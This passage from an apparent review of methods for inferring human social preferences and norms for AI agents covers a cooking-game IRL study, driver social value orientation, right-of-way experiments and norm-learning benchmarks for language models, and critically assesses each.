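The researchers inferred rewards using only round 1, which took place before the bot had helped anyone or declined to. They cut the recordings into short trips, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Of the 2,958 trips, 476 ended at the bridge. They inferred one reward from the Latino group's trips and one from the White group's. For comparison, they inferred a fully altruistic reward from trips that ended at the bridge and a selfish one from trips that ended at the pot.

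The reward is a small neural network that takes in 18 numbers describing the state of the game. Ten of them give the cook's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, and the direction the cook is facing. Four mark progress along the shortest route to the stove with an onion in hand. The other four show whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the cook is holding an onion, and whether the other cook is.

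The method resembles matching feature counts, except that the program compares visits to states. After each simulation, it adjusts the reward for each state in proportion to

μ_D − E[μ]

where μ_D is how often the participants visited that state and E[μ] is how often an agent trained on the current reward would visit it.

To summarise how generous a reward is, Oliveira and colleagues use a sharing ratio. They take sharing trips and cooking trips from the recordings, rescale the rewards at each step to run from 0 to 1, and compute

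sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

If the steps of a sharing trip average 0.3 and those of a cooking trip 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio was lowest for the selfish reward, followed by the White group's reward, the Latino group's and the altruistic one. Even the selfish reward had a ratio above zero, because both kinds of trip involve actions such as holding an onion.

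This ordering matches the participants' behaviour, but the match is weak evidence. With only two groups, a ratio unrelated to generosity would order them correctly half the time. The researchers inferred one reward per group, so the comparison does not show how much the ratio would vary with other players from the same group. The ratio also describes the reward rather than counting the onions an agent gives away, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.24 and 0.14.

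The values of individual features are easier to interpret. Onions in the pot have a high value in both groups' rewards. If that value is set to 1, the other cook holding an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward and 0.08 in the White group's.

The recordings are not enough to confirm that these numbers are the altruism levels they resemble. Everyone played with the same bot in the same kitchen, and with only one partner, an analyst cannot tell whether a participant was doing the bot a favour or simply liked playing that way. The feature is also a doubtful measure of generosity, because a trip ends when the participant puts the onion down, before the bot can pick it up. Any onion the bot held during a trip would therefore be one it had fetched itself or one from an earlier gift.

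### New layouts and a new task

Oliveira and colleagues next applied the same rewards to six new kitchen layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino group's reward had the higher sharing ratio in all six. But all six comparisons used the same two rewards, so a chance difference between them in the original kitchen could easily recur in every layout. The researchers also didn't have people play in the new layouts, which would have shown whether the two groups' behaviour there differs in the same way.

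The last test used a different task, called "keep or donate". An artificial agent and a poorer agent each have some money, and each loses 1 or 2 units per step in expenses. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the artificial agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2. At each step, the artificial agent chooses whether to keep its money or donate one unit. The artificial agent earns an average of 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it roughly breaks even. The poorer agent earns an average of only 0.25, so without donations it soon runs out of money.

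To apply the onion reward to money, the researchers had to decide by hand which features corresponded. They treated "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and kept the inferred values. At each step, the artificial agent therefore received a reward of 1 if it had money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 if the other agent had money. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out.

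The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often than the one with the White group's. Both tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The first agent still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed the expenses.

A rough calculation shows why. A donated unit lets the other agent keep going for about one more step, which is worth 0.27 or 0.08 to the donor. If the donation makes the donor run out one step earlier, the donor loses 2 in total, 1 in reward and 1 from the penalty. Donating is worthwhile if the chance of needing the unit is below about 13.5 per cent with the Latino group's values, or 4 per cent with the White group's. Given the researchers' mapping, the order of the two agents followed almost automatically from the values.

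A different mapping could have given different results. For instance, "agent has onion" seems at least as close to "I have the resource" as "onions in pot" does, and may have a different value. The designer in this test still wrote most of the reward by hand, and the participants' behaviour supplied one number per group.

Having Latino and White participants play the donation game would be a stronger test, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest this as future work. They caution that one narrow task may not capture a group's values, and cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when it was framed as a local gift-giving tradition.

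### Rewards, copies and team rewards

A program could also learn to copy each group's average behaviour without inferring a reward. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce a similar difference between agents in the original kitchen. They respond with the usual argument that an inferred reward can guide an agent wherever the same features recur. They add that a designer can inspect the inferred values and look for mistakes as the system continues to learn.

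The reply is reasonable, but the researchers did not test an imitator in the new layouts, so the experiment does not measure the advantage. Inspecting the reward also has limits when it is a neural network, since the value of one feature can depend on the others.

The experiment did not include a hand-specified reward either. A designer who knew how often a group shares could weight the other cook's soups in the agent's reward and adjust the weight until the agent shared as often as the group. If the designer instead wanted the two cooks to make as much soup as possible in total, they could use a team reward. The agent would then pass an onion whenever that raised the total, even if people rarely did so.

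The choice depends on whether the agent should behave like the group or achieve the best result for it. An agent that learns from a group's behaviour also learns the group's faults. Oliveira and colleagues warn that it could learn prejudice and discrimination, and suggest adding filters to what it learns and does. Designers would have to specify those filters separately.

### Sharing after receiving help

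Participants who received help in round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as they had in round 1. Those who received no help shared about as much as before. A fixed altruism level does not explain this, because the kitchen, what participants gave up by sharing, and the bot's need for help were the same in both rounds. A reward that matched the round 1 sharing of the participants who received help would predict only about half of their sharing in round 3.

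The participants may have been returning a favour. They may also have learned from the bot what the bridge was for, or concluded that players on the easier side were expected to share. The researchers did not ask them about their beliefs or intentions, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would matter to an agent joining the group whether the participants were returning a favour, which is owed to one partner, or following a norm, which applies to everyone. None of the 18 features records what the other cook did earlier, so the inferred reward could not represent either explanation.

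The stakes were also low. Participants received a flat payment ($2 for about ten minutes on the main recruitment platform), so giving away an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. They also note that they studied only one kind of behaviour in two cultural groups.

### Paying to help or harm a stranger

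Economists have estimated social preferences from choices that cost people real money. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, asked 174 Swiss students to make 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, and had them repeat the choices three months later. They paid out three randomly selected decisions per session, and students earned more than 50 francs on average. The model assumes that a person values an outcome at

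(1 − w) · own payoff + w · other's payoff

The weight w can depend on whether the person is ahead or behind, and on whether the partner has just acted kindly or unkindly. Dividing the formula by 1 − w gives an altruism level of λ = w / (1 − w), which is how much of their own payoff the person would give up to raise the other's by 1. The model also allows for errors, much as a quantal response equilibrium does.

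Unlike the cooking game, this experiment varied the price of helping from choice to choice, and students faced the same choices after a kind move by the partner, after an unkind move and after no move at all. The average student would pay about 33 cents to give the partner another dollar when ahead, but only about 10 cents when behind. If the partner had been kind, the 33 cents rose to at most 50. The average student's altruism level therefore ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the situation. The participants in round 1 of the cooking game had the easier side, so an altruism level inferred from their behaviour may be too high for an agent that is worse off than its partner.

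The average also hides people who want opposite things. When the researchers looked at how many students would pay to reduce the partner's income, the share reached 20 per cent in some situations. A model with one set of weights for everyone has to treat these choices as mistakes. Bruhin and colleagues therefore fitted a model that sorts people into types according to their choices, without defining the types in advance. It found three:

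| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give the partner $1 | pays 7 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | pays 86 cents to give the partner $1 | pays 19 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | no significant willingness to pay | pays 78 cents to take $1 from the partner |

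No purely selfish type emerged. The types were stable over three months and predicted how the students behaved in other games, including games about trust, reward and punishment. Predictions based on the three types, with 12 preference parameters, were almost as good as predictions based on separate estimates for each of the 160 students analysed, with 640 parameters. This is better evidence of transfer than the donation task provides, because the researchers compared the predictions with what the same people did. Among its errors, the model predicted that students who were averse to being behind would never repay trust, but they did when the cost was moderate.

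The proportions may not hold outside universities. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind, a combination that none of the three student types showed.

The method used in the cooking experiment would miss such types because it matches only the average number of visits to each state. Suppose a quarter of the players in one group share every onion and the rest share none, while everyone in another group shares a quarter of their onions. If both groups take the same routes and handle the same number of onions, their averages are the same, so the method infers the same reward for both. An agent trained on that reward would share occasionally with everyone, which no player in the first group does.

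### Different weights on shared values

Another approach is to infer a separate reward for each person, built from values that everyone understands in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, do this in two stages. The program first learns what each value means from comparisons, such as how much more comfortable one route is than another. It then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight that agent puts on each value:

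Rⱼ(s, a) = Σ wⱼᵥ · Rᵥ(s, a)

Here Rᵥ is the shared reward for value v, and wⱼᵥ is the weight that agent j puts on it. Two drivers can agree on which route is more comfortable but differ in how much they care about comfort.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents. In one task, firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what, and the program recovered their weights almost exactly. In the other, drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's. One driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights led to the same routes because roads in this network that save time also tend to save fuel. But they misrepresent what the driver cares about, and could lead to poor choices in a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel.

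The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail in multicultural societies. In the cooking game, for instance, one player might see passing an onion as generosity, while another might see it as basic fairness.

An earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), applied a related method to real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. A single set of weights on time, cost and comfort matched 80.7 per cent of the choices. Sorting the travellers into three groups with different weights raised this to 84.5 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, since the program put each traveller in the group that fitted best. It placed about 262 travellers in a group that mainly valued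 comfort, 88 in one that mainly valued time and 38 in one that mainly valued cost.

Although the program had no information about why people were travelling, business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences, but these may be differences between trips as well as between people. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may choose the cheapest train on holiday. An agent that assigned this person permanently to the time group would choose the wrong train for the holiday.

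In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the grouping to tasks with a sequence of decisions, with a separate policy for each group. In a simulated driving task, the program sorted 28 agents, which had 14 different sets of weights, into four to six groups that matched about 91 per cent of the agents' preferences. Separate policies work when each person has their own artificial assistant. If members of several groups share one assistant, a designer still has to decide how much each group's preferences should count.

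## Experiments and recordings of people negotiating right of way

Drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first in a few seconds, usually without speaking, while each reacts to the other. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 96 adults in a simplified version of this situation and used the results to write norms for an artificial agent.

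### Points for crossing first

In each game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their straight paths cross at one point, and each player can only speed up, slow down or hold a steady speed. From the balanced starting positions, both would reach the crossing after 10 seconds, so they collide unless at least one of them changes speed.

Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for each second spent changing speed, until none of the 50 are left. Whoever crosses first gains another 50. If they collide, the vehicle's player instead scores −100 and the pedestrian's player −150. The pair's combined score is at most 150, and it is −250 if they collide.

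Each player does best by going first, but a player who is sure the other will go first does better to give way than to crash. A courteous player and a selfish one may therefore brake at the same moment. Either order of crossing is a good outcome, but it is hard to settle on one in time.

Participants played in groups of three. In each game, two of them played each other and the third played a computer opponent, and nobody knew which kind of opponent they had. The 32 groups produced 3,456 games between people, each lasting about six seconds. Points mattered more than in the cooking game because the researchers paid participants according to their final rank.

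### What good encounters had in common

Yang and colleagues divided the pair's possible combined scores in games without a collision into three equal bands, split each band by who crossed first, and put all collisions in a seventh category. In the highest band, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the middle band, both accelerated and then one gave way. In the lowest band, both accelerated and then both braked before one crossed. In the collisions, neither gave way.

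From these differences the researchers drew three principles. They call the first outcome predictability, meaning that both players can tell early on how the encounter will end. To measure it, they trained a neural network to read the last second of movement and estimate the probability p of each possible ending: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

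h = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one ending is certain, 0.57 when one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, and 1.58 when all three are equally likely. It fell quickly in the best games and stayed high until late in the collisions. The researchers added up the entropy over each game and set the threshold between good and less successful games at a total of 5.27. A game would reach that total after about 3.3 seconds with all three endings equally likely.

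The second principle, value alignment, says that the players' attitudes should complement each other, with one claiming priority and the other yielding. The researchers measured it by calculating a social value orientation (SVO) for each player at every moment:

tan θ = exp(ū_other − ū_own − (u_own − m))

Here ū is a player's average speed so far, u is the player's current speed and m is the average speed of all participants. Pedestrians' speeds are doubled to put them on the same scale as the vehicles'. The angle is near 0 degrees for a player who races ahead and near 90 for one who hangs back. In the best games, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90 degrees. In the collisions, the sum stayed below 90.

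This result says less about the players' motives than it may seem to. Multiplying the two players' tangents makes the average speeds so far cancel out:

tan θ₁ · tan θ₂ = exp(2m − u₁ − u₂)

Two angles between 0 and 90 degrees add up to 90 exactly when this product is 1, which happens when the two current speeds average m. For example, if both players have covered the same scaled distance, and one is now moving 1 metre per second above the average speed and the other 1 below, their angles are 20 and 70 degrees. But two players who approach each other at the average speed get 45 degrees each, which also add up to 90, and they may be about to collide. The sum measures the pair's combined speed. A pedestrian who slows down for fear of losing 150 points also gets the same angle as one who slows down out of kindness.

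Yang and colleagues leave out negative angles, which would indicate spite, arguing that no player could benefit from lowering the other's score. Yet they paid participants by rank, so a player could earn more if an opponent scored lower.

The third principle, advantage awareness, is that the better-placed player goes first. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds. When both favoured the pedestrian, the pedestrian would reach the crossing after 7.8 seconds and the vehicle after 13.3. Players with a head start tended to cross first. When the starting positions were equal, the vehicle went first more often, presumably because its player had less to lose in a collision.

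This last principle comes closest to a norm in the usual sense, since it assigns priority to one side. The other two describe successful coordination. Players could sanction each other only by refusing to give way, so the games offer little evidence that they regarded any behaviour as wrong. The researchers also needed a hand-specified team score, the pair's combined points, to decide which encounters counted as good.

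### An agent that knows the principles

Before giving the principles to language models, Yang and colleagues told five models the rules of the game and asked each to maximise its own score, starting from moments in the recorded games. Three had a higher estimated risk of collision than people did but were no more likely to cross first. A fourth crossed first more often but took more risks, and the fifth was too cautious.

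The researchers then added the three principles to the instructions. They told the model that good games keep total entropy below 5.27 and the sum of the angles near 90 degrees. They also told it to speed up if both sides were hanging back and to brake if both were pushing ahead. The instructions allowed a vehicle to be assertive but asked a pedestrian to be more willing to yield. With this prompt, no model had a higher collision risk than people, and four of the five crossed first at least as often as people did. Some of the improvement may have come from the current entropy and both players' angles, which this prompt supplied and the others left out.

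Language models respond too slowly to play a six-second game against a person. The researchers therefore trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Another 24 adults each played 72 games against these networks, without knowing that every opponent was artificial. The table gives scores on a scale where games between people equal 100.

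| Instructions given to the language model | Pair's combined score | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the three principles | 143 | 124 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | 128 | 112 |
| Predict the opponent's next move before acting | 95 | 114 |
| Maximise own score | under 40 | about 50 |

The agent with the principles and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as pairs with the agent told only to maximise its own score, and 43 per cent more than human pairs. The human partners benefited most, averaging 68 points, compared with about 42 for people who played each other. The agent averaged about 51. The agent that predicted its opponent's moves scored well, but its partners scored less than people who played each other.

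Caution alone raised the combined score to 28 per cent above that of human pairs, about two-thirds of the lead achieved with the principles. Much of the gain probably comes from avoiding collisions, which this game penalises very heavily. If a pair scores 120 points in a game without a collision, colliding in one game out of ten would lower its average to 83, which is what human pairs scored. With milder penalties, the agent's lead over people might be much smaller.

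### Copying people and rewarding norms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn to coordinate by copying people. They trained four networks on human decisions, each from a different set of games: the best band, the top two bands, all games without a collision, and all games. They then ran a simulated tournament with these networks and the four agents from the table, in which each network played 1,000 games against each opponent in each role. None of the four networks performed as well as the agent with the principles.

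The imitator that had seen only the best games did worst of the four. The researchers attribute this to it never having seen people recover from an encounter that was going wrong. Theorists have found the same coverage problem in copying equilibrium play. Leaving out two-thirds of the score range also left fewer examples to learn from, which may have contributed. The imitators did not play against people, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

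A further test removed some of the principles from the instructions. Agents that lacked the third principle did badly against copies of themselves. Two identical agents may both aim for one to go first and the other to yield, but they need some difference between them, such as a head start, to decide which goes first.

In a separate experiment, the researchers turned the principles into a reward. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning, with the same network and the same mix of opponents. The first received a task reward for its own score, with small adjustments for progress, wasted movements and collision risk. The second received

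r = r_task + 0.010 · ΔW/100 − 0.010 · max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 · |S − 90|/90

where ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score, E the total entropy so far and S the sum of the two angles.

| | Task reward alone | Task reward and norm terms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated collision probability after training | about 0.15 | about 0.05 |
| Sum of the two SVO angles | about 75 degrees | about 90 degrees |
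| Total entropy | stayed high | about 2.5 |

In a larger tournament of ten agents, the agent with the norm terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The agent with only the task reward also scored fairly well, but its opponents did much worse.

Two rows of the table mostly confirm that the training worked, because the second agent lost reward whenever its entropy was too high or the angles did not add up to 90. The fall in collisions is more informative, but the norm terms may not be the cause. The researchers also doubled the weight on collision risk in the second agent's task reward, from 0.015 to 0.030. The term ΔW is also part of a team reward, since it rewards the agent for raising the opponent's expected score as well as its own. No agent received the team term or the heavier collision weight without the other changes, so the experiment cannot separate their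 effects. A plain team reward might have reduced collisions just as much. Advantage awareness has no term of its own in the formula, although the researchers describe all three principles as part of the reward.

### Whether the norms were in the recordings

Yang and colleagues conclude that the structure behind successful coordination cannot be recovered from imitation or task rewards alone. Their experiments support the narrower claim that four imitators and one agent trained on its own score performed worse than agents that had the principles. They did not test any inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method.

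The principles came from recorded trajectories, so the recordings must contain much of the necessary information, but the researchers extracted it themselves. They decided to compare games by combined score, invented the measures of entropy and alignment, set the threshold and wrote the instructions. Their agent therefore falls between the two approaches compared throughout this field, because they based its objective on observed behaviour but formulated it by hand.

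The games would suit a test of IRL. The analyst already knows how many points each outcome is worth, so would mainly have to infer how much weight players put on the other's points and how they feel about risk. How much a player lost by giving way changed from game to game with the starting positions. Every participant also faced two other people and a computer opponent that was sometimes aggressive, sometimes neutral and sometimes yielding. An agent trained on the inferred reward could then play against new participants, as could one given the written principles and one given a team reward.

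### Reading a driver's orientation from a merge

Recordings of real traffic have no known score. A driver who lets another car in may lose a second or two, but the recording doesn't show how much the driver values that time compared with a safer gap or a smoother ride. Analysts have to assume how drivers weigh these things before they can estimate how much drivers care about each other.

Schwarting and colleagues applied SVO to driving, and later work has built on this by keeping a running estimate of SVO for each nearby car. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses this estimate to predict where a car will go. The assumed reward for a driver has two parts, weighted by the cosine and sine of the SVO angle. The driver's own part might penalise hard acceleration or straying from a preferred speed, and the social part rewards safe distances and considerate lane changes.

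The program estimates the angle by Bayesian IRL, starting with a range of plausible angles and updating it after each short stretch of driving. As in other IRL methods, the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. Suppose that braking to let someone in has a reward of -1 for the driver and 2 for the others, and that not braking has a reward of 0. A driver with an angle of 0 degrees would brake 27 per cent of the time, and one with an angle of 45 degrees 67 per cent of the time. If the two angles seemed equally likely at first, seeing the driver brake once would raise the probability of 45 degrees to 71 per cent, and seeing it twice would raise it to 86 per cent.

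The real program considers a continuous range of angles. It also uses an attention mechanism to learn which moments in the last three seconds of driving are most informative. It takes the average of the resulting distribution of angles as its estimate and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. A second network then uses the car's recent movements, its estimated angle and the automated vehicle's planned route to generate possible paths for the car over the next five seconds.

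Zhou and colleagues illustrate the estimates with a merge on the I-80 motorway in California, taken from the public NGSIM recordings. Vehicle 46 approaches at about 16 metres per second, and its driver wants to move into the lane of vehicle 45, which is travelling at about 7. The program starts both estimates near 0 degrees. After about one second, vehicle 46 brakes and its estimate rises to just under 45 degrees. Vehicle 45 stays slow, and its estimate climbs to about 135 degrees, which the researchers interpret as strong altruism. Vehicle 46 completes the lane change after about six seconds, and both cars speed up. The estimate for vehicle 46 then rises towards 135 degrees, while the estimate for vehicle 45 falls to about 22.

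Some of these estimates are hard to accept. At 135 degrees the cosine is negative, so the formula describes a driver who wants to be worse off, which goes beyond altruism. The researchers also state, in one place, a starting range that ends at 90 degrees, and no evidence could move an estimate outside that range. After the merge, both cars sped up, but the program interpreted this as growing altruism in one and growing selfishness in the other.

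Vehicle 45 was already driving at 7 metres per second before the merge began, perhaps to make room or perhaps because it was stuck in slow traffic. Its estimated angle changed by more than 100 degrees within a few seconds, whereas scores on the psychologists' money-dividing test are stable. The program's angle therefore seems to reflect what a car is doing at the moment rather than its driver's lasting attitude.

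### Slow cars and considerate drivers

The difference between slowness and consideration matters even more when researchers calculate the angle directly from movement. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, define it by

tan θ = distance the other car moved / distance this car moved

over the same short interval. Two cars at equal speed both get 45 degrees. A lorry doing 10 metres per second beside a car doing 20 gets 63 degrees, and a car at a standstill in a jam gets 90 degrees, the value for pure altruism.

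Wang and colleagues applied this formula to 36 lane changes on the US-101 motorway in which another car was in the way. The other driver yielded in 16 cases and passed first in 20. Drivers who yielded had higher angles, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that more prosocial drivers are more likely to give way. But the result would have looked much the same if every driver had been equally selfish, because drivers who yield slow down, which raises the angle by definition, and because the researchers had used the angles to help decide which cases to label as yielding.

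A driver's concern for others is easier to see in how the driver's own actions affect them. The master's thesis *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026) proposes counting only these effects, such as forcing a neighbouring car to brake. A driver would then get no credit just because a neighbour happens to be moving freely. However, the proposed measure still gives credit for driving slowly near other cars at a junction, whatever the reason.

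### Reckless or selfish

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, object that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own safety and little about anyone else's, from a reckless driver, who cares little about either. The angle measures only how drivers divide their concern between themselves and others, not how much concern they have in total.

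Suppose that a driver who squeezes into a tight gap gains 1 in time saved but loses 2 in safety, and the driver behind also loses 2 in safety. A selfish driver who gives their own safety full weight waits, because 1 − 2 = −1. A reckless driver who gives safety only 0.3 of its normal weight goes ahead, because 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. An analyst who describes each driver's preferences by a single angle sees a move that leaves both drivers worse off. No angle between 0 and 90 degrees makes the move worthwhile, and the closest fit is 0, pure selfishness. If the analyst allows negative angles, the reckless driver looks spiteful.

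Tian and colleagues add a second number, λ, which in their formula stands for overall concern with safety and comfort, and not for an altruism level:

R = λ · (cos φ · own safety and comfort + sin φ · others' safety and comfort) + own goal

A reckless driver has a low λ, whatever the angle φ. The social part of the formula also omits other drivers' goals, because a driver can usually tell whether someone else is safe but not where they are going or how urgently. This is a reasonable objection to models of altruism in which every agent knows what the others want.

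The researchers use λ to create varied traffic for simulations and do not infer it from recordings. An inferred λ would not distinguish someone who is twice as eager to arrive from someone who cares half as much about safety, because both weigh time against safety in the same way. A parent rushing a child to hospital could therefore get the same λ as a habitual risk-taker.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the motive

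Inferred rewards can still be useful for prediction. On the NGSIM recordings, Zhou and colleagues predicted cars' positions over the next five seconds with an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best older method. They then replaced the running estimate of SVO with a fixed angle for every driver. The error rose to 0.33 metres at 0 degrees, 0.31 at 45 and 0.36 at 90. Updating the angle therefore reduced the error by about 3 centimetres compared with fixing it at 45 degrees, which treats every driver as moderately cooperative. A summary of recent braking and acceleration might have improved the predictions just as much, without assuming anything about what drivers value.

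*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) compares inferred and hand-specified rewards more directly. It uses highD, a set of recordings of German motorways, to study cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a small gap and forces the car behind to brake. Both kinds of model assume that the two drivers play a quantal response equilibrium. The older model uses a reward that its designers based on the physics of driving, while the new models infer the reward from the recordings.

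When the older model predicted a cut-in, it was right only 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for the best inferred reward. Another version, which also considered how the encounter had developed, caught more of the actual cut-ins, though the most that any version caught was 49.0 per cent. This is evidence for inference, but the comparison was uneven because the older model's designers built it for lane changes in general, whereas Song chose features for cut-ins in particular. A hand-specified reward designed for cut-ins would have been a stronger baseline.

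Correctly predicting what a driver does not confirm why the driver did it. A driver may give way out of kindness, from fear of a crash, or because the law requires it, and all three explanations can predict the same braking. Researchers can check the braking against the recording, but not the motive. Mixed traffic also raises the averaging problem found with the cooking game's group rewards. Koev adds that a single reward may instead arbitrarily favour one type of driver.

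In theory, an analyst can separate concern for others from other motives by watching the same person with partners who behave differently. More recordings like those in highD would not allow this, because each driver is in view too briefly. The highD recordings cover about 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 kilometres, or about 400 metres per vehicle. At motorway speed, that is about 15 seconds per driver, with few chances to meet different partners. Recording volunteers over many journeys would provide more variety, and researchers could ask them afterwards why they had given way. People may not know or admit their reasons, but their answers would be evidence separate from the driving.

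In a simulation, researchers can also check the inferred motives, because they set the true ones. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, simulated five vehicles merging onto a motorway, with known weights on reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and saving effort. They could therefore measure errors in the predicted paths and in the inferred weights separately. Recorded traffic allows only the first measurement.

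## Tests of language models entering a community with unknown norms

In the traffic experiment, Yang and colleagues gave language models written principles to follow. A newcomer to a group seldom gets such instructions and has to work out the rules from what the others do and what they object to. Language models can do this without the list of candidate rules that the Bayesian learner needed in the orchard simulations, because they can write a guess in ordinary words. But their training text describes many human norms, so a model that behaves properly may be following a rule from that text and have learned nothing from the group.

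### Norms that models already know

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply familiar norms that nobody mentions. It uses 550 simulated first-person scenes, each with an everyday goal that a model can reach in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. For example, it can cross a road at the crosswalk or walk straight across. The instructions state only the goal, and the model replies with a list of actions.

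GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A hint that named a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. In the scenes about washing used dishes, the models reached the goal in 64.7 per cent of trials but never followed the norm. When the instructions included the rule, they followed it in 42.7 per cent of trials.

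The models almost certainly knew about washing up, so the difficulty seems to lie in noticing that a norm applies. A further test with Gemini 3 Pro supports this. Its compliance rose from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent when it was given a description of the relevant objects and their locations, with no mention of a norm. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5 per cent. However, people wrote the descriptions and chose which details to include, so they had already done much of the noticing for the model.

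### An early test with the ultimatum game

An assistant that joins an unfamiliar group also has to learn norms it could not have known beforehand. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Simulated users all followed the same hidden policy, such as "be selfish when making offers". One copy of GPT-4 read the record of the games and wrote a policy for the assistant, and other copies followed that policy in the games. The researchers repeated this cycle five times.

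After one revision, the assistant's offers closely matched the users'. The evidence was unusually clear because selfish users always offered nothing and altruistic users always offered everything. When 80 per cent of the users were selfish and 20 per cent altruistic, the assistant became selfish in about 80 per cent of runs. It learned one policy per run, so it never represented the group as a mixture.

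The researchers then had the assistant divide grams of medicine after it had learned a selfish policy from games about dollars. Its offers moved strongly towards altruism, the default the researchers had arbitrarily given it. They treat this as a failure to generalise. But the recorded games don't show what the users would have done with medicine, because people who keep all the money might still share medicine. The assistant filled this gap with its default, whereas Oliveira and colleagues filled the same gap by hand when they applied a reward learned from onions to money.

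GPT-4 had also learned the concepts of selfishness and altruism before it was given any games, so it only had to identify which of these policies the users were following.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

Li and colleagues removed that help by inventing 50 rules with no practical purpose. Their benchmark, NormGym, groups them into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
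| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green shirts bottom left and blue shirts bottom right |

A model could not have read in its training text that people in orange shirts sit at the top left of this particular café, or work it out from what would be useful to the group. Success is therefore good evidence of learning. But newcomers in real life have a clue that the model lacks, because many real rules serve an obvious purpose.

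The newcomer enters a café drawn as a grid, with six to ten agents in all. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step it moves one cell or waits. Simple planning programs control the other agents. Agents can make forbidden moves, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step, visible to everyone. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to observe. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and breaking the norm loses 20, as much as both goals are worth together.

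The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a list of positions. It replies with its reasoning, an action, its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The last guess then stays fixed while the model takes three tests in the same café and three in another layout, such as a bank or a library, with new goals and starting positions. The researchers arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is off limits, the newcomer first has to sit near it.

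### Results for seven models

The main measure is joint success, which means completing both goals without any violations. The table gives it as a percentage. All columns except the last refer to the café where the model learned the norm.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
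| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Four smaller open-weight models, Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

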